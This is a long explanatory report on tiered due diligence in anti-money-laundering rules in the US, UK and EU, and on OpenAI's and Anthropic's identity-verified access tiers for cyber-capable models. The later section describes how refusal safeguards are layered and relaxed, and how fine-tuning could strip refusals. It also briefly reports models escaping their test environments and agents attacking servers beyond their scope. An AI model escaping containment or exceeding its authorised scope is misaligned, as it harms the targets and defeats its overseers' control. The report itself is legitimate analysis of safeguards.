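The private banking rule is narrower than FATF's requirement for foreign PEPs. It covers a foreign minister with $3 million in a private banking account at an American bank. If she instead keeps $200,000 in an ordinary savings account, the bank has to consider her position as part of her risk profile, but no rule automatically requires it to establish her source of wealth. The private banking rule does not cover US officials.

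For correspondent accounts, the further checks apply to only some foreign banks. FinCEN explains that these include banks licensed by a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative. The United States must be a member of that body and agree with the designation, so FATF cannot trigger the checks on its own.

### FinCEN's changes in 2026

FinCEN made or proposed several changes to these rules in 2026. The first, on 13 February, removed the duty to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. A property company with a separate account for each of its 30 buildings used to answer the same questions 30 times. Banks now have to identify the owners when the company opens its first account, when facts call the earlier information into question, and when the bank's own risk-based procedures require it. Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership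 Verification Requirements* (2026) notes that in the last case the bank can keep the old information if the customer confirms, even orally, that it is still accurate.

The banks' trade association welcomed the order and said that American banks open 140 to 160 million accounts a year (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements*, 2026). The order affects only a small share of these. According to Holland & Knight, FinCEN originally estimated that the 2016 rule applied to about 8 million new accounts a year, or 5% to 6% of that total, and the order helps only with those that existing customers open.

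The old rule had one accidental benefit, which was that it made the bank ask about owners at intervals. If Carla sold her half of the business to a stranger and Calder then opened a second account, the bank would have asked about the owners again. Now the bank may not learn of the sale until its next review.

In April, FinCEN proposed a broader rule on banks' anti-money laundering programmes. It would require banks to give more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones (National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026). The proposal is closer to FATF's risk-based approach than anything in the older rules, although it still does not create named levels. Comments closed on 9 June. If FinCEN adopts the proposal unchanged, it will take effect 12 months after the final version is published (Mondaq, *FinCEN's Revisions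 To AML/CFT Program*, 2026).

On 17 November, FinCEN proposed to amend the 2016 rule itself. The proposal would make February's relief permanent and let banks collect ownership information from third parties, such as data companies, if the customer certifies it. FinCEN also asked whether a bank should have to act when earlier information seems unreliable or when it seems inaccurate. The wording matters if Carla sells, because her details were reliable when Ana gave them but would now be out of date.

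The rest of the proposal concerns immigration. In May 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14406, directing the Treasury to strengthen due diligence against risks that he linked to unlawful immigration. The proposal would bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. The tax authority issues these numbers to people who need to file taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work where other risk factors justify it, but would not require them to.

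WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) advises banks to use this power carefully, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine their reasons for using it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The proposal shows that a risk-based system leaves much room for politics, since a government can add its own priorities to the risks FATF asks it to assess.

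### The American ownership register

A separate American rule about companies provides the strongest evidence that evaluation can push a country to legislate, and also shows the limits of evaluation. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found that serious gaps in US law kept the authorities from getting accurate ownership information in time. It rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies.

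In January 2021, Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Reporting began on 1 January 2024. That year, FATF raised the US rating on Recommendation 24 by two grades to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). JD Supra attributes the upgrade partly to the Act and partly to the 2016 due diligence rule.

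FATF was only part of the cause. American police and prosecutors had wanted a register for years, and FinCEN issued the due diligence rule in May 2016, seven months before FATF published its evaluation. But FATF had criticised the same gap in 2006, and the US government, knowing that assessors would return, had reason to act before they arrived.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies and US persons from reporting, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. FATF's assessors had visited in March 2026, and the plenary adopted their report at its meeting of 28 to 30 October (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). FATF (2026) published the evaluation on 1 December.

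The United States received a high or substantial rating on nine of the 11 outcomes and was compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. FATF described the system as "mature and highly capable" (quoted in Jarvis, 2026, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*). The United States received the lowest grade on the other two outcomes, transparency of ownership and supervision outside the financial sector, where lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies have no comprehensive duties to check their customers.

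The US rating on Recommendation 24, on company ownership, fell to partially compliant, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the report at length. The assessors compared the estimated 11,667 foreign companies that would report each year with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover, and said the United States had not shown that the narrower scope was proportionate to the risk. State registries generally do not collect ownership information either. If Calder were a Delaware company, its bank would usually have no official record to compare with Ana's statement about Northmoor.

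FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two forms of monitoring, and gave it three years to carry out a list of actions, including removing the exemption for US persons. FinCEN instead plans to delete the information it has already received about US persons. American companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption.

Enhanced follow-up is separate from the grey list. A low grade is also unlikely to make foreign banks that need dollars avoid American customers, so the United States can ignore this criticism more easily than a small country could. Canada received weaker grades for effectiveness overall, with only six outcomes rated substantial and none high. But it had no low ratings and only four partially compliant ones, and it went into regular follow-up.

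### The United Kingdom: the 2017 Regulations

The UK implemented the EU's 2005 directive through the Money Laundering Regulations 2007, under which the FCA prosecuted NatWest. The current Regulations, which implement the 2015 directive, replaced the 2007 Regulations in June 2017 and stayed in force when the UK left the EU. They still set most of their thresholds in euros. Standard checks apply to new business relationships, most occasional transactions of €15,000 or more, and transfers above €1,000. They also apply whenever a firm suspects a crime or doubts the information it collected earlier.

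The Regulations allow but do not encourage a firm to simplify the checks if it determines that a relationship or transaction presents a low degree of risk. The firm can then adjust the extent, timing or type of the checks, but it must still monitor the customer closely enough to notice anything suspicious.

Enhanced checks are mandatory in seven situations:

- The firm's own assessment, or information from the authorities, points to a high risk.
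- The customer, or another party to a relevant transaction, is established in a country on one of FATF's two lists.
- The firm has a correspondent relationship with a foreign financial institution.
- The customer is a PEP, or a PEP's relative or close associate.
- The customer has supplied false or stolen identity documents, and the firm still proposes to deal with them.
- A transaction is complex or unusually large, forms part of an unusual pattern, or has no apparent economic or legal purpose.
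- The case can by its nature present a higher risk for some other reason.

In 2017 the sixth item covered transactions that were "complex and unusually large" and had no apparent purpose. In January 2020 the government changed "and" to "or" and made the lack of purpose a separate trigger. Read literally, the new text required enhanced checks on every complex transaction, even one that was normal for the customer, such as a property developer's purchase involving three lenders and a chain of companies. Draft amendments that the Treasury published in September 2025 would narrow "complex" to "unusually complex".

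The rule on listed countries has changed more often. The UK first followed the European Commission's list, then kept its own after leaving the EU. Since January 2024, the Regulations have referred directly to FATF's lists "as they have effect from time to time", in the words HM Treasury quotes. British firms' duties therefore change whenever FATF changes a list, without a vote in Parliament. FATF offers the grey list only as information, but British law attaches a duty to it.

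For a company, "established" means incorporated in the country or having its main place of business there. A company run from London but incorporated in the British Virgin Islands, which was grey-listed in February 2026, therefore needed enhanced checks. The same draft amendments would limit the automatic duty to countries under FATF's call for action. That would have cut the Treasury's list of February 2026 from 25 countries to three.

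The EU and the United States keep more control over the effect of FATF's lists. The European Commission normally follows FATF but has to adopt a legal act, which the European Parliament can block. FATF took the United Arab Emirates off its grey list in February 2024, but Parliament objected to the Commission's first attempt to do the same, and the country stayed on the EU's list until August 2025. In the United States, according to National Law Review, a bank's duties come from domestic law, and grey-listing alone does not require enhanced checks on every customer connected with the country.

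The other main amendment of January 2024 softened the treatment of domestic PEPs after politicians complained. Industry guidance, which the Treasury approves for each sector, provides much of the remaining detail. A court deciding whether a firm has broken the Regulations must consider whether the firm followed that guidance.

### One politician in three systems

If a member of the national parliament opens an ordinary current account in her own country, with her salary as the only income and nothing else to suggest higher risk, FATF would not require enhanced checks. The EU and the UK require them, but the United States does not.

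The American bank can still look more closely at her if, for example, a defence contractor sends her $50,000. If she opens an account in London instead, she is a foreign PEP there, and the British bank has to apply the full enhanced checks to her, even though her salary is the same.

| | EU, under the regulation that applies from July 2027 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Member of the German Bundestag, at a German bank | Member of the House of Representatives, at an American bank | Member of the House of Commons, at a British bank |
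| Does her office trigger extra checks? | Yes | No; the special rule covers only foreign officials | Yes, but the bank must start by assuming that she presents a lower risk than a foreign PEP |
| Level of checks | Enhanced | Ordinary identification, risk profile and monitoring | Enhanced, but less extensive than for a foreign PEP |
| Source of wealth and source of funds | The bank must take adequate measures to establish both | No specific duty | The bank must take adequate measures to establish both, but public records may be enough |
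| Senior management approval | Required | Not required | Required |
| Her husband's account | Enhanced checks | Ordinary checks | Less extensive enhanced checks |
| After she leaves office | The bank must manage the remaining risk for at least 12 months | No change | Enhanced checks for at least 12 months, and longer if the risk justifies it |

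## Whether tiered due diligence reduces illicit finance

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom check the same politician differently, and nobody can say with confidence whose approach stops more illicit money. In the largest experiments, banks and firms that sell companies asked risky customers for much the same documents as low-risk ones. A study from Colombia suggests that tougher rules can push drug money out of banks, but it doesn't show that they shrink the drug trade.

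### Four separate questions

Evaluating tiered due diligence means asking whether firms carry out the checks, whether the checks detect criminals, whether crime falls as a result, and how much the checks cost. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the next. A bank may ask every high-risk customer for their source of wealth and catch nobody, because the launderers have good forgeries. It may report a launderer whom the police never investigate. Even if the police convict him, someone else may take over the business and continue the laundering.

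Researchers can study the first question by posing as customers, and the second partly by following what happens to suspicious transaction reports. The third is much harder because nobody knows how much illicit money there is. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime uses a range of 2% to 5% of world output, or roughly $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year. If the true figure fell from 4% to 3.2%, laundering would drop by a fifth, or about $800 billion a year, but both figures would still be within that range. Nearly every country has also adopted the FATF rules, so there are few countries without them to use as a comparison. Costs are hard to add up because they include accounts that banks never opened and loans they never made, as well as compliance officers' salaries.

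The case for tiers, rather than for checks in general, depends on how well firms sort their customers by risk. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, ten of whom are launderers, and can afford enhanced checks on 100. The checks expose half of the launderers examined. If the bank picks the 100 at random, it will include one launderer on average and have an even chance of catching him. If its risk ratings put six of the ten in the enhanced group, it will catch three on average for the same money. Most research on money laundering rules doesn't separate the effect of sorting customers from the effect of having any checks at all.

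### What company sellers asked for

The best-known test of the first question is Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* (2012). The three political scientists posed as 21 fictitious consultants who each wanted to buy a shell company, a company with no real business of its own. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies, in 182 countries. FATF's standards cover these firms, but many countries, including the United States, did not regulate them.

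In each email, a consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed, and stressed confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random so that any difference in the answers would come from the email and not from the kind of firm that received it. In the harmless version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities.

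Two people coded every answer separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A provider was compliant if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document, partly compliant if it asked for weaker identification, and non-compliant if it asked for none. Providers that refused or did not reply were coded separately. Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no documents at all.

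Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 25.2 providers in tax havens to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the separate American sample, about 3,000 emails produced only ten requests for certified identification. Because poorer countries did better than rich ones, the researchers blame unwillingness to enforce the rules more than a lack of means. The havens had also been under heavy international pressure, and several licensed their providers.

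The most important question for the tiers is whether providers asked more of riskier customers. The table gives the results from outside the main American sample, with percentages of replies calculated from the published counts. The last row shows results for a harmless consultant who offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

| Customer | Emails sent | Replies | No identification | Some identification | Certified identification | Refused |
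|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,118 | 616 (55%) | 16% | 30% | 34% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 199 (46%) | 19% | 30% | 33% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 178 (42%) | 13% | 26% | 37% | 24% |
| Offer of extra payment | 381 | 191 (50%) | 12% | 35% | 28% | 25% |

Risky customers got fewer replies, but those who got one faced much the same demands. Findley and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the corruption signal made providers less compliant. They count certified requests as a share of all emails, which fell from 18.9% to 15.2%. Most of that fall comes from providers that did not answer, and the share barely changed among those that did. Comparing only the replies is also flawed, because the most careful providers may have been the ones that did not answer.

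Some providers screened out the consultant who sent the terrorism email by ignoring him. Most of the silence had nothing to do with risk, since 91% of the providers outside the United States that had never answered also ignored a bland follow-up. But the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the harmless one, and because the researchers assigned the emails at random, that gap must come mainly from the email itself. The consultant who sent it had to approach 18.5 providers to find an untraceable company, compared with 11.5 for the harmless consultant and 11.3 for the one who looked corrupt.

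Reminding providers of the FATF rules made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority reduced the share of emails that received an offer without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%, but the share that received a request for certified documents stayed at 0.4%. The threat of enforcement seems to have made American providers less likely to reply, without making them ask for more documents.

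These results bear directly on the tiers, but they cover only the first exchange of emails. The top category was certified identification, so a provider that also asked for proof of the source of wealth scored no higher than one that asked only for a notarised passport. Some providers might have asked harder questions after the customer had filled in a form. Even so, a firm that asks an unknown procurement consultant from Uzbekistan for no identification has skipped the ordinary checks that enhanced due diligence is supposed to build on.

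The team repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without identification rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, while requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, possibly because some providers had become more careful. The two groups of providers differed, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but a decade of stricter law had produced no visible improvement. The paper also finds that, in the first round, places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant providers, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

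### The same test on banks

Many company sellers have no supervisor, but banks do, so the researchers tested banks next. They legally set up a dozen companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks asking for accounts. Everything in the emails was true, including the names, because lying to a bank can be a crime.

The companies came from places chosen for their reputations: Australia and New Zealand as the low-risk comparison, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles for tax evasion, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. Some emails also said the owner would not reveal his identity. The stated turnover was set at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million to test whether richer customers faced less scrutiny.

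*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021), a draft of the study, reports 3,532 replies, a response rate of 22.7%. Banks refused or ignored the Pakistani companies and the secretive owners more often. They also made them fewer offers, both with and without a requirement to identify the owner. Banks mostly responded to risk by turning the customer away, and those that stayed interested did not ask for more information. Turnover made no significant difference. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk than they were.

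The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, which accompanies the published study, uses milder wording, describing banks as moderately responsive to risk, though the effects were small, and not responsive to reward. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow routines, with a clerk sending every new company the same list of documents whatever the email says. That would explain why large profits made as little difference as obvious risks.

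The experiment would not detect whether a bank that sends everyone the same first list later applies enhanced due diligence when it assesses an application. British evidence suggests that many banks did not. The FSA's visits for its 2011 report showed that over half of the banks failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers, according to Findley and colleagues. Some bankers explained the failure by saying that the customer was "very nice". Because the visits covered complete files, they provide some of the evidence that the experiment's emails could not. Neither method tests monitoring after the account is open, which is where NatWest went wrong with Fowler Oldfield.

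Complaints about de-risking also fit this pattern, in which banks accept or refuse customers without adjusting the questions they ask. Under a risk-based approach, a risky but honest customer should be able to get an account by answering more questions. If the bank either asks the standard questions or refuses, it turns that customer away and accepts a dishonest one who looks ordinary.

### FATF's own ratings

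FATF's own evaluations have found similarly poor results. FATF grades countries on how well their banks and other firms apply preventive measures in line with their risks, including tiered due diligence and the reporting of suspicions. In a 2022 review of 120 jurisdictions, it gave 97% a low or moderate grade, and a moderate grade means that the country needs major improvements. In 2019, David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, complained that firms were ticking boxes and said of these measures that "there's a 100% failure rate", a remark that Findley and colleagues quote.

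The grades depend partly on how countries apply the tiers, but a low grade doesn't identify which part of the system failed. A country might score badly because its estate agents report nothing, even if its banks sort their customers well. Assessors also judge processes, mostly from documents and interviews, rather than the amount of money laundered. FATF now grades the financial sector separately from lawyers, estate agents and similar professions, which should make the grades more informative but makes them hard to compare with the old ones.

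### What happens to the reports

Suspicious transaction reports are the main way a bank's checks can lead to an arrest. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports EU countries received, and that this share had hardly changed since 2006.

A report can be useful without starting an investigation. The police may find it two years later when they look up a suspect's name, and a count of new investigations would miss this. The low share may also reflect a shortage of investigators. But some of the waste probably comes from the lopsided incentives seen in the HSBC case.

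The number of reports is no better a measure of crime. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied American banks that gained from the growth of shale gas in unrelated states. These banks filed fewer reports, although shale growth elsewhere should not have changed how many criminals used them. Filing evidently depends partly on a bank's own business. If reports fall, crime may have fallen, or banks may have become less interested in finding it.

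None of these figures separates reports on enhanced-risk customers from reports on everyone else. That breakdown would help show whether the tiers pick out the right customers. If customers in the enhanced group made up 5% of a bank's accounts and 40% of the reports that helped an investigation, its risk ratings would be useful. If they made up 5% of both, the ratings would be no better than choosing customers at random.

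### Drug money in Colombia

Colombia offers rare evidence of what happens when a country tightens its rules. In July 2008 its financial regulator ordered every bank to build a system for managing money-laundering risk. Banks had to know all their customers, check them against international lists of suspicious people and report unusual transactions. Because the banks needed time to build these systems, the effects appeared only in early 2010, when the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors more than doubled in one quarter.

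Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026), in *Drug money and bank lending*, compared municipalities with high and low levels of drug trafficking, before and after the change. They could not observe trafficking directly, so they estimated it from the amount of cocaine the authorities had seized in each place before 2008. They used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether deposits slowed more in the high-trafficking municipalities than elsewhere. A national recession would slow deposits in both groups, so it would not affect the comparison.

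Deposit growth slowed in the trafficking areas. The paper's earlier conference version, *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, estimates a coefficient of −0.016 on exposure to trafficking. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (0.75), a typical gap between municipalities, therefore corresponds to a fall of 1.2 percentage points in yearly deposit growth, from about 9.5%. The effect appeared when enforcement became stricter, some 18 months after the rule, which suggests that the rule alone had achieved little.

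The traffickers might have driven their cash to a bank in a quieter town. To test this, the researchers looked at money that Colombian residents held in Switzerland, Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. It fell by about 37% relative to holdings in lower-risk countries, which they take as a sign that less money was being laundered overall. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in April 2009 the G20 countries began a campaign against bank secrecy that put pressure on these same places, and it gave Colombians who were hiding only unpaid taxes a new reason to move their money out.

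The money may also have moved outside the banks. Slutzky and colleagues mention illegal gold mining as a possible alternative, since launderers can pass off drug money as proceeds from gold. By 2011, 63% of Colombia's mining sector operated illegally, up from 36% a decade earlier. Cocaine production did not collapse, and the estimate for 2017 was 31% higher than the year before. The rule appears to have made banks less useful to traffickers, but there is no sign that it reduced how much cocaine they produced.

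Some of the harm fell on honest firms. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas lent less in other parts of the country. Among small firms that borrowed from these banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 9.3% larger fall in sales and a 24.3% larger fall in financial debt. Satellite images of night lights also showed less economic activity in the affected areas, so the business had not just moved to other firms or the informal economy.

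These findings concern money laundering policy as a whole. The Colombian rule introduced customer checks, list screening and reporting together, while prosecutors were becoming busier. The data cannot show whether closer checks on riskier customers contributed anything.

Research from Mexico points to the same displacement problem. Aldama-Navarrete's *Dark Banking?* found that cartel activity raised deposits in local banks. After voters elected a government that promised law and order, money flowed into branches of American banks along the border. Researchers who looked only at Mexican deposits could have mistaken this shift for a fall in laundering.

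### Ronald Pol's estimate

The most quoted claim about the third question comes from Ronald Pol's 2020 paper *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* Pol compared about $3 billion a year in recovered criminal money with about $3 trillion in criminal proceeds and concluded that anti-money laundering policy affects roughly 0.1% of criminal finances. He also estimated that compliance costs firms more than $300 billion, over a hundred times what the authorities recover.

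Pol's figure for the share of criminal proceeds recovered is uncertain because both the proceeds and the recoveries are guesses. Many countries publish poor figures on confiscation, and the total for criminal proceeds comes from the same kind of rough estimate as the United Nations range. Europol calculated a much higher share for the EU, where authorities froze about 2.2% of estimated proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Better figures would probably still show that the policy recovers little of the money. If Pol's proceeds were three times too high and his recoveries three times too low, the share would still be only 0.9%.

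A more serious objection is that confiscation is only one of the policy's aims. If low account limits make laundering so expensive that a small gang gives up, the authorities confiscate nothing and Pol's fraction shows no effect. The fraction also leaves out a launderer who goes to prison after spending everything. But it can overstate the effect too, because ordinary police work would have found some of the confiscated money without a bank's help.

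Pol therefore has good evidence that criminals keep nearly all of their money, but much weaker evidence about how much more crime there would be without the rules. His estimate does not measure the effect of the tiers, because it would be just as low if banks sorted customers perfectly but prosecutors never applied for a confiscation order.

### What it costs, and who pays

Estimates of the total cost are even less reliable. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that favours free markets, puts the cost of compliance to UK banks at £34 billion a year, which is about £500 per person and twice what the country spends on policing all other crime. The figure comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services to banks and benefits if the problem looks large. There is no comparable figure for how much of this banks spend on enhanced checks, or how much they save by simplifying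 the rest. A government would need to know both before changing the thresholds between tiers.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small banks. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2020), in *AML Enforcement Banks and the Real Economy*, found that after enforcement became stricter, small banks left the American counties most prone to laundering and large banks expanded there. Unlike in Colombia, the local economy did not suffer. House prices and the number of small businesses rose, as did wages and jobs in trades that serve local customers. Tighter rules can evidently help or hurt honest borrowers, depending on who takes over the lending.

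University of Maryland research, described in Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, found that many banks take extreme precautions while others, such as TD Bank, ignored illicit deposits. Gao and colleagues think that criminals and lax banks find each other. If they do, a careful bank that spends more on enhanced checks may mostly send launderers to a lax competitor, and a supervisor would achieve more by making the lax bank do the ordinary checks properly.

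## Identity checks and access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, built their own tiers within a year, while banks have had more than twenty years to learn to match their checks to the risk. Both companies' strictest checks concern computer security, where an attacker and a defender may need the same answer. A hospital's security team might ask for a program that exploits a flaw in its patient database, to prove the flaw is real and test the repair. A blackmailer would ask for the same program, and the companies can't tell from the request who is asking, so they restrict this kind of help by default and relax the restrictions for customers they have verified.

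OpenAI and Anthropic ask customers more questions when they want a more powerful product, whereas banks ask more of customers who pose a higher risk, even if they only want an ordinary account.

### OpenAI's first checks

In April 2025, OpenAI announced formal identity checks that organisations had to pass before using its latest models, according to *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* by the research firm Forrester. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. Forrester thought that OpenAI also wanted to tie each developer to a single organisation. That would make it harder for one person to verify a string of shell companies, but OpenAI would still learn little about what the developer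 wanted the model for.

Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, considers users' purpose as well as their identity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added further levels for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused vetted users less often, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

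### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

The programme now has two main levels under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) introduced Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for work that includes attacking systems with permission.

A refusal can come from two places. OpenAI trains its models to decline some requests, and separate software screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. In August OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue removed the screening on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its general models, but the trained refusals remained. For Daybreak Red, it trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and to perform better on certain security tasks. OpenAI then measured how often each combination completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack:

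| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, passing the checks for Blue makes almost no difference. An impostor would have to reach Red, so the checks at Red matter far more. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The test leaves out most of the work that Blue is for, such as analysing malicious software, so it is weak evidence of how useful Blue is to an honest defender.

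By late November, OpenAI described the levels in its help pages roughly as follows:

| Level | Who may apply | What OpenAI checks | What the customer gets | Monitoring and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application to Daybreak | Identity, for organisations that need verification | General models with the usual refusals | Usual safeguards; eligible business customers can ask OpenAI not to keep their data |
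| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Identity, planned work and account security | Fewer refusals on some general models | Monitoring; approval does not include an exemption from data retention |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same, with stronger verification and access controls | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on more of the general models | As for Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations that already have Red | A separate approval and a verified security setup | GPT-6 Cyber | Extra monitoring; customers whose data OpenAI does not keep must set up a special safety system |

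The benefits of Blue depend on the model. A hospital team with Blue approval meets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the usual refusals on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's flagship, Astra, also keeps its usual refusals at Blue, although OpenAI says it is working to change that.

A large contract does not guarantee approval for Daybreak. Once a customer is approved, an administrator must still enable it for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app a user must turn it on before making a request. Someone at the hospital who only wants help with a booking system therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards. Customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may not resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders.

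OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, a technical page for developers, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data, which can change what the model refuses. If OpenAI allowed it, a customer with access to Blue could try to train away the remaining refusals without passing the checks for Red.

### Hardware keys

A thief who takes over a verified account also gains its approval. OpenAI therefore decided to require individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026. The passkey is stored on a small device that the user plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* notes that a thief cannot steal it with a phishing email. The page adds that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

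OpenAI gives existing members until 1 October to register at least two secure ways to sign in, including one physical key, according to its later help page. They can no longer use a password or a code sent by text message. Members who lose all their keys and recovery codes may permanently lose their accounts. Those who don't comply can still use ChatGPT with standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. New applicants also show a government ID.

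A key protects an honest member against thieves, but it does much less to stop a member from lending the key to someone else for a fee, as money mules do with bank accounts.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. An organisation approved for Red still needs OpenAI's approval for this model, and its software can send requests through OpenAI's API only from internet addresses on an approved list.

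The emphasis on scope followed what CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) calls a summer of hacks in which models escaped their test environments. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI officials said that customers would have to pass further identity and security checks. They also said that the model would report back to the company more often during risky requests, and that OpenAI would watch more closely for rule-breaking by the model itself.

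Bank checks have no counterpart to that last safeguard. An AI agent that an honest tester has directed at one server may go on to attack another, whereas a bank account does not send money by itself. OpenAI might not be able to prevent such an attack even if it knew everything about the tester.

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their refusals. The problem is similar to drug money moving from a strict bank to a lax one, except that someone who downloads an open-weight model may not have to deal with any company that could check them.

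### Keeping a record of use

A bank can compare this month's payments with last year's because it keeps records of both. AI companies have promised some business customers that they won't keep records of their requests. Under OpenAI's zero data retention, for example, the company does not keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request. This protects trade secrets and medical records, but it also removes the evidence that would connect separate requests.

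Suppose someone asks on Monday how to list the computers on a network, on Wednesday how to tell which of them run outdated software, and on Friday how to exploit a flaw in that software. A network administrator might ask any one of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in. An exchange office can add up Ana Ruiz's three visits only if it recognises her on Friday, and an AI company must similarly be able to link the three requests.

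OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. To address this, it previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal, while OpenAI's promise not to retain the customer's data still applies. Customers with zero data retention must have this system in place before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

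According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention period for business customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. This gives investigators more to read, but it also leaves more data that could be stolen or obtained by court order. OpenAI's system depends on its software recognising the right patterns, because staff may be unable to return to the original conversation when a signal is ambiguous.

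### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity. It makes more extensive checks in its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded on 6 October. When it announced the expansion on X, the company said it was adding tiers for "authorized offensive work", such as testing a system by breaking into it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

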